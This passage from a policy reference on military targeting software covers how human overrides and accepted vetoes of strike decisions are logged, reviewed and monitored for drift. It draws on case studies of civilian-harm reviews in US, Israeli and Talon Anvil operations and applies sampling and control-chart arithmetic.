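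The outcome is the hardest entry to get right, and it may change years later. In 2018 an American air strike near El Burr in Somalia killed a woman and a child, as US Africa Command later admitted. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* describes a later review, prompted by new information from civil society groups. Because someone had kept the video for seven years, assessors could re-examine it with new methods. They also interviewed more people, and concluded in 2025 that the strike had killed a teenage boy too.

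### Logging the vetoes that people accept

A log of overrides alone can't show whether the machine or the people were right. In the first example of this reference, the software issued 100 vetoes and people lifted 26, of which 8 were wrongful. Very different software and people could produce exactly the same 26 overrides:

| | Accurate veto, careful people | Poor veto, careless people |
|---|---|---|
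| Right vetoes | 80, of which people lift 8 | 10, of which people lift 8 |
| Wrong vetoes | 20, of which people lift 18 | 90, of which people lift 18 |
| Overrides | 26, of which 8 wrongful | 26, of which 8 wrongful |
| Accepted vetoes | 74, of which 72 right | 74, of which 2 right |

The two cases differ only in the accepted vetoes. With the poor veto, the force unknowingly gives up 72 lawful strikes, and its people do worse than chance at telling a correct veto from a wrong one.

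Checking an accepted veto takes some work because there is no strike damage to inspect, as there usually is after an override. The reviewer has to find out, for example, whether a clinic was open that afternoon. The building is still standing, so a later drone flight or a telephone call may settle the question. A force that can't check every accepted veto can check a random sample.

Reviewers should also sample strikes that the software allowed. If a school is missing from the no-strike list, the software does not veto a strike on it, so the log contains no veto or override to review.

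### Making records hard to alter or lose

The simplest protection is to let people add to a record but never replace what is there. Corrections go in as new entries with a name and a time. Numbering the entries in sequence makes a missing one easy to notice.

Software can also make alterations visible with a hash, a short code computed from an entry's contents. Changing even one letter of the entry gives a different code. If each new entry includes the code of the one before it, anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute every later code to hide the change. A person who controls the whole log could do that, so the system should send the latest code every hour to an office outside the chain of command. A hash can't stop someone from entering a false reason or destroying the log, so the force also needs other evidence, such as video, to check the reasons against, and a second copy of the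 log stored elsewhere.

Carelessness may lose more records than fraud does, as with the mislaid Hawija video. In 2021 Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, reported that the US military had forgotten that it had admitted killing up to 12 civilians in a 2017 raid on a Yemeni village. The military blamed an "administrative mistake". Each record of an override should therefore link to the strike's video, damage estimate and casualty reports, and someone should regularly test whether an outsider can retrieve them all.

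If the log fails, an ordinary override should wait until the log works again. Troops under attack can't wait, so the emergency exception needs a fallback, such as a recorder on the aircraft whose contents are added to the log when the aircraft lands.

### Three layers of review

A force could review overrides at three different speeds. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Review | Who does it | What they may order |
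|---|---|---|
| Notice at the moment of the override | A duty officer in another headquarters | Stop the strike; preserve video and data |
| Case review within five days | A targeting officer, a lawyer and a software specialist, none of them involved in the strike | Retrain someone; suspend their override authority; correct the data; pause other strikes that share the fault; refer the case for investigation |
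| Monthly review of patterns | The higher headquarters, with an inspector from outside the chain of command | Correct, harden, soften or withdraw a veto; move override authority to another echelon; change the training |

Notice of an override is useful mainly if it arrives before the weapon hits. Arkin's design notifies legal counsel, which may deter a bad override, but a duty officer with the authority to intervene can stop the strike. That officer doesn't need to be sure the override is wrong to ask for ten more minutes.

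Case reviewers must judge separately whether the veto was right and whether the person who lifted it decided sensibly given what they knew. Suppose the drone video showed a boarded-up clinic, but patients had moved into the basement. The override was wrongful because the strike should have been blocked, yet the officer may have done everything one could reasonably ask. Retraining that officer would achieve little, whereas changing how long a drone must watch a clinic might save people next time. If reviewers look only for casualties, they would also miss an officer who lifts a veto without reading it and happens to hit an empty building.

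Suspending an officer's override authority should be quick and need little proof, since the officer keeps their post and someone else can decide in the meantime. Reviewers should restore the authority just as readily if they find that the officer acted well.

The monthly review can find patterns that no single case reveals. If crews lift a fifth of clinic vetoes in the first half of a month and three-fifths in the second, the logged version numbers may show that the software was updated in between. Sorting the same records by officer, unit, type of veto and time of day might instead trace the rise to one tired night shift. Small numbers will mislead, though, because an officer who lifts three vetoes out of four may have done so because those three were wrong.

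### How many overrides to review

It is tempting to review a sample, as auditors do. Suppose a force makes 40 overrides in a month, 2 of them wrongful, and reviewers pick 10 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the wrongful overrides is

1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 0.44

So more often than not, the reviewers' sample would miss both wrongful overrides, and the chance of it including both is below 6 per cent. The reviewers would need to examine 27 of the 40 overrides for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrongful one, so they might as well examine all 40. Every override should therefore get a case review while there are few enough to make that practical.

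Reviewing every override works only if the reviewers can keep up. If 8 overrides arrive daily and the reviewers finish 5, the queue grows by 3 a day and reaches 90 cases after 30 days. If they take the oldest first, a case arriving then waits 18 days. A promise to start each review within three days would fail in less than a week. Doubling the staff on day 30, so that they finish 10 a day, would take another 45 days to clear the queue.

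Reviewers who fall behind should still examine every override that cited the no-strike list, used the emergency exception or may have hurt civilians. They can sample the rest at random, without telling units in advance which cases they will pick. They should also publish the number of overrides they have not reviewed, so that no one assumes those were checked and found proper.

Large wars will make it harder to review each override individually. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), a study for the Pentagon's centre on civilian harm found that such wars may require assessing harm across a whole area rather than incident by incident. Overrides should be much rarer than strikes, so reviewers should be able to keep examining them one by one for longer. If overrides aren't rarer, the monthly review should report that.

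### Two Australian proposals

Two of the draft procedures in The Cove's 2026 article cover logging and reviewing overrides. They are ideas for units to try, and the Australian Army has not adopted them as policy.

The Cove article proposes a "bias-flag protocol" for marking AI-recommended targets that rest on suspect data. A flag changes the paperwork and the trigger for a later review, but doesn't stop the strike. The grounds for a flag are that the source of the data is unknown, that a partner supplied the data, or that the model was recently updated. Each unit would decide who may raise a flag and what paperwork it requires.

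This suits overrides because it puts the most effort where the data are worst. If the no-strike list is a day old, an officer who lifts a veto might give one sentence of reasons. If a partner supplied the list and nobody can say when it was last checked, the officer might have to attach independent evidence. The weak point is the "partner-supplied" flag. Australian forces often use partners' tools, so the flag could be on for nearly every strike, and people would stop noticing it. A separate flag for "partner-supplied and unchecked" would help.

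The other proposal is an automatic after-action review for strikes that began with an AI recommendation. The record lists the model, its confidence, the evidence that people used to verify the target, and any data flag. The unit then sends its records to its parent formation, which reviews them together and uses what it learns to inform doctrine. Units would decide who convenes the review, how long to keep the records and how often to send them.

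An automatic trigger helps because nobody has to accuse a colleague to start a review. But the proposal covers only strikes that went ahead. A force that copied it for machine vetoes would also need to include vetoes that were accepted, and would have to send some cases outside the unit, since The Cove relies largely on a unit's existing habit of reviewing itself.

### How the United States reviews civilian harm

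The United States has published more than most countries about how it reviews strikes. Just Security traces the current system to press reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, after which the Pentagon adopted an action plan in 2022. An instruction of December 2023, DoDI 3000.17, then told every command to assess civilian harm in a standard way. The Department of War's casualty report describes the procedure:

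1. A cell at the command collects reports of harm from troops, the press, aid groups and local people, and compares them with its own strikes. If no American operation fits, it may recommend closing the case.
2. People who were not directly involved in the strike examine the available evidence. They decide whether it is "more likely than not" that American forces harmed civilians.
3. The commander approves the assessment, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation.
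4. The command keeps the assessment and can reopen it if new evidence appears.

The instruction applies this duty to secret operations too, and it requires assessors to identify the causes of harm as well as count the victims. A review of overrides could adopt both requirements. The American procedure begins when somebody reports harm, but this review should begin with the override itself, which the software can log, because a wrongful override in a place with no telephone signal may produce no report.

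The assessors' independence is also limited. They must not have taken part in the strike, but their report goes for approval to a commander who may be responsible for the forces that carried it out.

The Department of War reported 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three air strikes on Yemen in April. Singh and Ali (2026) report for Reuters that the Pentagon's figures for 2024 were two killed and two injured. The assessors of the three Yemen strikes did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. Fifteen other incidents in Yemen and three in Africa were still open on 1 February 2026.

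Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counted 208 people killed and 341 injured in the same Yemen campaign. A Yemeni group that visited several of the sites helped with the count. The open cases may explain part of the gap.

Even the official figures contain an error that a better record would have revealed. The report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in the strike near Saada, but the text beneath it lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The published total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure, but if the text is right, the total is 132.

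US forces hit a girls' school in Iran on 28 February 2026, and the inquiry into the strike has stalled. In mid-July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry had been with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reported that Central Command's chief said in May he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. By July, Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in the war.

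### What happened to the reviewers

In 2025, the Pentagon cut most of the people who did this work. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the program and that none of them wanted to abolish it.

| Office | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
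| Whole program | Just under 200 people | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Central Command's team | 16 according to ProPublica, 10 according to The Intercept | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | About 40 | 9 |

Central Command had said it needed at least nine people for the work. Military.com's *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reported that the Army had closed the centre and folded it into other offices, but the centre's annual report shows that it survived with nine staff. The Intercept reports that officials barred those staff from investigating the school strike.

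The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully carried out any of the action plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025. Some failures came before the cuts. The steering committee took until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each task, and the central guidance never set minimum standards for an assessment, such as a list of questions to answer. Then the Army stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm that it had planned to start using in October 2025, and the committee stopped meeting. The Joint Staff disputed several of these findings but, according to the Office of Inspector General, supplied no new evidence.

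Outside critics are harsher. Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments* finds that the United States went backwards in 2025 on almost every indicator, including tracking, investigation and public reporting. It also finds clear improvement in the Netherlands, but no system in Britain for tracking or investigating civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses the Trump administration of pretending to respect the law while dismantling the offices that protect civilians. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that the retreat has contributed to more civilian casualties and left victims without redress.

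The cuts may well have caused deaths, but the published evidence doesn't prove it. The Yemen strikes came early in the cuts, the fighting in 2025 was heavier, and early accounts attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence. However, Central Command had warned that a smaller team would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. It is much easier to establish that the cuts damaged review, because one person can't assess all the strikes in a war.

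In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, but no decision seems to be public. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation when allies met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians, an effort it had co-founded.

Written requirements, meanwhile, have grown. The 2023 instruction still applies, and the U.S. Air Force added civilian-harm requirements to its targeting doctrine in May 2026. An override rule could fail in the same way, because every review could still be compulsory with nobody left to do it. The rule should name the review posts and state what happens if they are empty. One fairly drastic option is to move override authority up an echelon until the posts are filled.

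Software may make up for some of the lost staff. The centre built an AI assistant that cut the time for validating information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, but the centre's report gives no error rate. It seems sensible to use such a tool to sort a backlog, but letting it decide whether an override was wrongful would be risky, especially if it relied on the same data as the veto.

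### Does logging deter justified overrides?

An officer who knows that a lawyer will read the full log entry may leave a wrong veto in place to avoid trouble. If the strike would have stopped a rocket crew, people may die as a result. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for strikes, but the worry is reasonable. Logs are also meant to deter some overrides.

The best way to keep the log from discouraging justified overrides is to record accepted vetoes too. If it records only overrides, accepting the veto is always safer for an officer's career. When reviewers also ask why an officer let a plainly wrong veto stand, officers have to justify caution as well. The force can then check whether officers accept a larger share of wrong vetoes after the log is introduced.

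Reviewers can also promise not to punish honest mistakes, but not immunity, because commanders have a legal duty to act on suspected war crimes. A workable rule is to punish only false entries, deliberate breaches and overrides made without looking at the objection.

### Does secrecy rule out outside review?

A full record of an override may reveal sources, weapons and the exact conditions that trigger the veto. An enemy who obtained the record could learn how to trigger the veto, so it is unreasonable to ask a force to publish the log unredacted.

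Secrecy limits who may read the log, but inspectors and members of parliamentary committees can hold security clearances. They also need a right of access that the people under review can't refuse. The American inspectors lacked this right in practice. Officials did not let them watch a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the action plan's progress.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists classification as one of the barriers to understanding what a military AI system did, and calls on states to agree on good practice in auditing and post-action review. A force could go some way towards this by publishing quarterly totals of vetoes, overrides, wrongful overrides and unreviewed cases, late enough to be of little use to an enemy. The Pentagon already publishes the date, place and toll of strikes it thinks killed civilians,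 which is arguably more sensitive.

Outsiders also bring facts that the force doesn't have. Reports from non-governmental organisations prompted all 15 open Yemen assessments, and the boy at El Burr would still be missing from the official count if civil society groups had not written in. A force should give such groups a way to send evidence about a strike, even if it can't tell them that someone overrode a veto to carry it out.

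## How override rules weaken under operational tempo, and how to slow it

A force can write good override rules and still stop following them within months of a war starting. Operational tempo is the rate at which a force must make and carry out decisions. As it rises, vetoes arrive faster than people can answer them, and everyone involved looks for shortcuts to save a few minutes, most of which make sense at the time.

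### Six ways a rule loosens

A campaign might start with the earlier rule that only a higher headquarters can lift a no-strike list veto, and that an officer from outside the unit must agree. Pressure can weaken this rule and others like it in six ways, most of which leave a trace in the log.

1. Authority moves down. The headquarters takes twenty minutes to answer and requests pile up, so it lets brigade commanders lift these vetoes themselves. They answer faster, partly because they have fewer sources to consult and more reason to want the strike. In the log, the rank beside each override falls.
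2. Exceptions grow. The first commander who stretches the definition of an emergency gets the strike and hears no complaint, so others do the same. Emergency declarations rise while reports of attacks on the force do not.
3. Thresholds rise. A commander who may accept five expected civilian casualties keeps having to send cases up, so the limit goes to ten. The software then stops blocking many of the strikes it used to block. The override rate may even fall, which makes this change easy to miss. The sign to look for is a drop in vetoes per hundred strikes while the force is still hitting the same kinds of place.
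4. People grant overrides in advance or in batches. An officer with sixty vetoes on one night's target list clears them together. The log shows dozens of overrides with the same time and the same reason, or one clearance that covers a district instead of a building.
5. The second key goes to a subordinate. The officer in the other headquarters is hard to reach at three in the morning, so the commander's deputy gets the credentials. Refusals dwindle, and the second answer follows the first within seconds.
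6. Engineers make a hard veto soft. This tends to follow one memorable mistake, such as a rocket crew that escaped because the software took a warehouse for a clinic. The next update adds a button. Overrides then appear in a category that should have none.

Small changes of this kind multiply, so wrongful overrides can become much more common without anyone proposing a large change. In the earlier example of 120 correct vetoes, two independent keyholders wrongly lifted 1.2 of them. If the second key goes to a deputy who agrees automatically half the time, the figure rises to 6.6, and if the deputy always agrees, it rises to 12. If the commander who wants the strike then takes over the first key and lifts a fifth of the correct vetoes, it reaches 24, twenty times the original figure.

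### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, named this process "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book is about an accident on 14 April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. An American radar plane was controlling the airspace at the time.

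The written orders should have prevented it, because they barred other aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it and gave aircraft inside the zone their own radio frequency and transponder code. But the helicopters often had work just inside the border early in the day, so they went in before the fighters. They also kept using the frequency and code meant for outside the zone. The controllers on the radar plane had got used to paying helicopters little attention. These habits had caused no disaster in nearly three years.

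The fighter pilots' orders led them to expect an empty zone. They got no reliable friendly signal from the helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and fired.

Snook argues that the people who write the rules plan for the day when every unit depends on every other, but on most days the units hardly depend on each other. A shortcut then saves effort and does no harm, so it becomes the normal way to work. Each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules, so the accident happens when the units do depend on each other.

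A second key can fail when each keyholder relies on the other to check. For example, a commander might check less because an outside officer will check too, while that officer's deputy has been approving requests for weeks on the assumption that the commander has checked. The patrols over Iraq are a weaker example of the effects of operational tempo, because they had become routine and nobody was in much of a hurry. Boredom can weaken a rule just as haste can, so a force shouldn't expect override rules to recover by themselves when the fighting slows.

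The rules in the three campaigns below governed approval by humans, so these cases are better evidence of how people behave under pressure than of how they would treat a machine's veto.

### Strike approval in the war on Islamic State

Until early 2016, nearly every American strike in Iraq and Syria that put civilians at risk needed formal approval from the four-star general at Central Command in Florida. Military Times (2016) reported in April that the Pentagon was delegating this authority to lower-ranking commanders to speed up approvals. *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that the commander of the task force fighting Islamic State, or a deputy, could now accept the risk instead. A directive on 26 December 2016, during the battle for Mosul, streamlined the process again. The Washington Times (2017) attributed the directive to Lieutenant General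 Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition, and reported complaints that the old rules had turned requests for firepower into bureaucratic nightmares.

President Trump took office a few weeks later and loosened control further. PBS reported that commanders had been frustrated by needing approval for routine tactical decisions under the previous administration. Townsend told TIME that Trump's "total authorization" had allowed a more aggressive campaign.

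In March 2017 an American strike in Mosul killed more than a hundred civilians. The Daily Signal's *In Shift From Obama, Trump Leans on Military in Fight Against Terrorism* reports that Pentagon officials stressed that the rules of engagement had not changed, though Townsend acknowledged that the military had sped up the process of providing strikes. Both statements can be true, because the wording of a rule may stay the same while a different person applies it with less time. Anyone who compares only the texts will miss that change. Andrew Exum, a former Pentagon official, told the Daily Signal that "you can't delegate risk", because the consequences of a bad strike quickly reach the political level.

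These were open decisions by people entitled to make them. The story of Talon Anvil, a secret cell of about twenty people led by Delta Force soldiers, is closer to Snook's. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the cell frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, described how in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, a radio interview:

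1. An ordinary strike required the cell to watch the target for a set time and get a yes from a commander, who might have a lawyer in the next seat.
2. Troops about to come under attack could skip all of that and call in a strike in self-defence.
3. The commander too often said no or told the cell to wait, so the cell began to call most of its strikes self-defence, including some far behind the front line.

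Philipps estimated that the cell launched 80 or 90 per cent of the strikes in the campaign. In the Times' account of a 2019 strike at Baghuz, an Air Force officer who reviewed the cell's strikes said that by late 2018 it was claiming the self-defence exception for about 80 per cent of them.

Some pilots refused to drop weapons, and intelligence analysts in the United States argued with Talon Anvil by telephone, but the cell had the final word. In March 2017 it ordered a 500-pound bomb dropped on a building in the village of Karama, although the drone team had seen no movement there, had picked up no enemy radios and wanted to wait. Women and children stumbled out. The team counted more than two dozen people dead or badly hurt and reported it at once. When the Times asked about the incident years later, Central Command officials said it had never happened.

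Philipps' sources also noticed that bad strikes came in clusters. The soldiers rotated out after about three months, and a cluster could mean a new team had arrived. A force that reviews overrides by month and by shift could see the same pattern and give each new team less authority for its first few weeks.

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had directed strikes, made the best defence of the cell in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). Bryant argues that every strike cell worked under a senior commander, and that American rules allow self-defence against "hostile intent" as well as incoming fire and extend it to allied forces. A strike on an artillery piece miles from any fighting may therefore count as self-defence. On this view, the cell was following the rules as written. Bryant later joined the Pentagon's civilian protection programme as a senior adviser,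 and ProPublica reports that he lost the job in the 2025 cuts.

Even if Bryant is right about the law, the exception had stopped working as an exception. When four strikes in five use the fast route, a supervisor can no longer tell from the label which troops are in danger. That supports the narrower emergency test suggested earlier.

The effect on civilians is harder to establish. Larry Lewis, an analyst who took part in a 2018 review for the Pentagon, found that the proportion of civilian casualties rose every year the cell operated and reached about ten times the rate for similar operations in Afghanistan. Bryant quotes the summary of a 2018 review, which found that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". Both findings can be true, because fighting had moved into crowded cities, which would raise the toll under any rules, and because delegating approval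 isn't the same as avoiding it through self-defence claims. The military classified nearly everything the cell did, so outsiders can't separate these causes.

### Israel's approval rules after October 2023

Israel loosened its rules for approving strikes within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023, according to a New York Times investigation published on 26 December 2024. At 1 p.m. on the day of the attack, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, the military's high command issued an order that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on a much wider range of targets and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian lives, and only rarely ten or more.

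The Times also reported an order of 8 October that allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, a limit the military removed two days later. Commanders approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each would endanger more than a hundred people. The reporters interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

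Israel's forecasts of civilian harm got worse while its limits on that harm rose. It used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days. Officers often estimated how many civilians were at risk with a crude model based mainly on mobile phone use across a whole neighbourhood, with little surveillance of the building itself. If such estimates are often too low, a limit of 20 can allow strikes that endanger more than 20 civilians. A veto that compares a forecast with a limit would have the same weakness, so a force should treat a switch to a rougher forecast as a change to the rule.

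The best-known report of very short checks was by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six intelligence officers described Lavender, software that marked people as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although the officers understood the software to be wrong about one time in ten. That left hardly any time to look for signs that the software had made a mistake.

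The army disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently followed the law. The accounts of 20-second checks come from a few anonymous officers and may not describe every unit. The evidence for the higher limits is stronger because the Times also reviewed military records.

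Snook's theory explains little of this, since the high command loosened the rules deliberately and all at once. The Times found that Israel tightened some rules from November 2023 and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when striking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. The rules remained much looser than before the war. People easily start measuring later changes against the new limit, which is a good reason to write down the old one and a date for returning to it.

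### American authority to strike, 2025

In the United States, the level of command that holds this authority has changed with the president. The first Trump administration gave commanders more freedom to strike outside recognised war zones, and President Biden took much of it back. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a directive that eased White House control over air strikes and special operations raids outside those zones and widened the range of people commanders could target. Hegseth confirmed the report.

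Hegseth, who has called restrictions meant to protect civilians "stupid rules of engagement", as Common Dreams reported, cut most of the staff who worked on civilian harm. Supporters of the cuts argued that American planning already included the laws of war and that extra review made forces less effective in battle, according to Newswav.

Nobody has shown publicly that the 2025 directive governed strikes in the later war with Iran, so it can't by itself explain what went wrong there.

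### Approving strikes on Iran in 2026

Official statements about the Iran war give the number of targets US forces hit, but not how long anyone spent approving them. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reported more than 1,000 targets on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

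The average interval between targets doesn't show how long an officer spent on each. Ten officers sharing the 1,000 targets would each have approved about seven a day over two weeks of planning, but would have had a little over 14 minutes per target if they did it all in the first 24 hours without sleeping. The public figures fit either case, and the Pentagon has released none of the logged times needed to judge the approvals.

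The strike on the girls' school in Minab on 28 February is the only case with some detail about approval. The Pentagon has still not published the findings of its inquiry. In May, Cooper said the inquiry was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, and that it was nearing its end, according to Reuters (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). On 20 October, Hegseth said it was continuing and that the results would come out in due course, according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026). The account below relies on anonymous officials and on members of Congress who cite press reports.

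An override rule could not have repaired either of the two failures listed in a letter of 13 July from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026). First, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that did not connect to the main targeting database. Second, people looked at the site several more times and never updated that database.

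The other failure bears directly on overrides. CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and approved the strikes anyway. Two of its sources said they did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that there were repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again.

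If this is right, Minab is probably the closest public example of people overriding a machine veto of a strike, though the warnings apparently blocked nothing and so were at most a very soft veto. The warnings also change the lesson of the early accounts, which attributed the strike to old data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. But software can check a record's age without knowing what the building is, and this check seems to have worked.

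Under the rule suggested earlier, only fresh evidence would have cleared such a warning. That is close to normal practice, which The Intercept (2026) describes as corroborating a target with other intelligence and viewing it as close to real time as possible. The senators note that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so there was probably time to look again at a fixed building.

Nobody has said how many targets carried the warning, and the lessons of this case depend on that number. If it appeared on 30 of 1,000 targets, commanders ignored a rare and specific alarm. If it appeared on 900, they faced the same problem as doctors who see too many drug alerts, and the force had gone to war with a target list that its own software had flagged as mostly stale. That would call for more analysts and a smaller first wave as well as a stricter override rule.

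Lessons from the inquiry have been slow to spread. According to CNN's sources, Central Command restricted access to interviews with those involved, which could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. A US official told CNN that the case needed a thorough, independent investigation and that the delay came from failures going back years. That may well be true, but a force can send out a one-page warning about stale targets without deciding who was at fault.

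### When looser rules are a sensible adaptation

Rules written in peacetime rest on guesses about what a war will be like, and some of them will be wrong. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law requires, so relaxing one can be lawful. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper that urges policy attention to military autonomy, accepts that deciding faster than the enemy brings real advantages. Bryant points out that delegation exists to get help to ground troops when every second counts. A commander who keeps a slow rule out of respect for procedure may lose soldiers.

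A rise in overrides may also mean that the machine's vetoes have become less accurate. Suppose people used to lift 10 of every 100 vetoes, 8 of them wrong and 2 right, and now lift 30. If a faulty map has made the software block many lawful strikes, the 30 might include 28 wrong vetoes and 2 right ones. If people have grown careless, they might include 9 wrong and 21 right. The override rate is the same in both cases, so reviewers can tell them apart only by examining the individual vetoes.

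| Evidence | Points to adaptation | Points to erosion |
|---|---|---|
| The written change | Dated before practice changed, with a reason | Dated afterwards, or missing |
| A sample of vetoes | The software is wrong more often than it was | The software is as accurate as before |
| Wrongful overrides | A steady or falling share of all overrides | A rising share |
| Reach of the change | The district or type of target that caused the problem | Everywhere |
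| After the fighting slows | The old rule returns | The looser rule stays |

By these tests, the 2016 delegation looks mostly like adaptation, since officials announced it, gave a reason and named the new authority. Talon Anvil's self-defence claims look mostly like erosion. Israel's order was written, dated and later partly withdrawn, but it was very broad. The table doesn't show whether a change was right, because a government can fully document a reckless rule. The harm to civilians needs to be judged separately.

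### Expiry dates and signatures from above

The simplest safeguard is to give every relaxation of the override rules an end date. If a headquarters lets brigade commanders override vetoes that protect clinics during an assault on a city, the permission might lapse after 14 days unless somebody renews it. People seldom tighten a rule that is causing them no trouble, and an expiry date restores the stricter rule automatically.

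The permission may expire during the worst week of the battle, so the software should warn everyone three days ahead, and the responsible headquarters should be able to grant one 72-hour extension by telephone. More likely, renewal will become a habit, with the same form going through every fortnight for a year. Requiring each renewal request to include figures for vetoes, overrides and wrongful overrides would help. After the second renewal, the force should either change the permanent rule openly or let the permission end.

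A second safeguard is to bar anyone from loosening a rule for themselves and require the signature of the officer one echelon above whoever requests the change. This should apply to all six routes listed, including a software update that turns a hard veto soft and a transfer of the second key's credentials. The signing officer is usually under less pressure than the requester and can see whether several other brigades have requested the same change, which would suggest a fault in the software.

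This safeguard takes time when time is short, and the senior officer may be very busy. A reasonable compromise is to let a commander loosen a soft veto alone, once, for 24 hours, with immediate notice to the echelon above. If nobody signs by then, the old rule returns. This exception should not apply to hard vetoes. If a faulty map blocks lawful strikes across a district, the commander can use the bypass permit described earlier.

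Requiring a superior's signature to loosen a rule doesn't help when the pressure to loosen it comes from the top. Israel's high command issued the order of 7 October, Hegseth signed the 2025 directive, and CNN's sources blame senior commanders for bypassing the warnings before Minab. For changes made at the top, the best available check may be promptly notifying someone outside the chain of command, such as a legislative committee with security clearances. Notice doesn't delay a strike, and a leader who knows the committee will ask about a change has some reason to limit it. The check is weak if the committee's majority also wants the looser rule.

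### An alarm on the override rate

Slow changes are hard for the people involved to notice, so a force should also count its overrides. Factories have used control charts to detect such changes since the 1920s. A control chart shows a normal level and a limit, and a result beyond the limit prompts someone to look for a cause.

Suppose reviewers have examined a quiet period closely and are satisfied with how people used overrides. People lifted 10 per cent of vetoes, and the software issues 50 a week. The expected number of overrides is 50 × 0.10 = 5. If each veto is an independent case, the standard deviation, a measure of ordinary week-to-week scatter, is

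√(50 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 2.12

The usual limit is three standard deviations above the expected number:

5 + 3 × 2.12 ≈ 11.4

So 12 or more overrides in a week should set off the alarm. If nothing has changed, that will happen by chance about once every 310 weeks, or roughly every six years.

Each week, the force should recalculate the alarm limit from the number of vetoes, while keeping the expected override rate fixed at 10 per cent. In a busy week with 200 vetoes, the expected number of overrides is 20 and the alarm goes off at 33. Without this adjustment, the alarm would go off in every busy week and people would soon ignore it.

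The alarm catches large jumps quickly and small ones slowly. If the true rate rises to 30 per cent, the chance of an alarm in the first week is 86 per cent. At 20 per cent the chance is 29 per cent a week, and at 15 per cent it is about 6 per cent.

Recalculating the baseline from recent weeks to keep it up to date can hide a gradual increase in overrides, because the baseline rises with them. Suppose weekly overrides rise by one every four weeks, while vetoes stay at 50 a week. The table compares an alarm that keeps the original baseline with one that uses the average of the previous four weeks.

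| Week | Overrides that week | Fixed baseline: alarm at | Recalculated baseline: alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 13 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| 29 | 12 (fixed alarm goes off) | 12 | 20 |
| 61 | 20 | 12 | 30 |

By week 61 people are lifting 40 per cent of vetoes, four times the original rate. The recalculated alarm has not gone off, because each month looks much like the month before. Real counts would scatter around these values, so the fixed alarm would probably go off well before week 29. The recalculated alarm might also go off once or twice by chance, but the high week would then become part of its baseline.

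To catch slow drift sooner, the force can also investigate when weekly overrides stay above five for eight weeks in a row. If nothing has changed, the chance of this in any given eight weeks is about 1 in 2,100. In the example, it happens in week 12.

A fixed baseline will eventually need resetting, because new software or a different kind of war may make the old rate meaningless. The force should reset it only after reviewers have examined a fresh sample of vetoes, and the officer one echelon up should sign the reset, as with any other loosening. The chart should keep the old line so that newcomers can see how far practice has moved.

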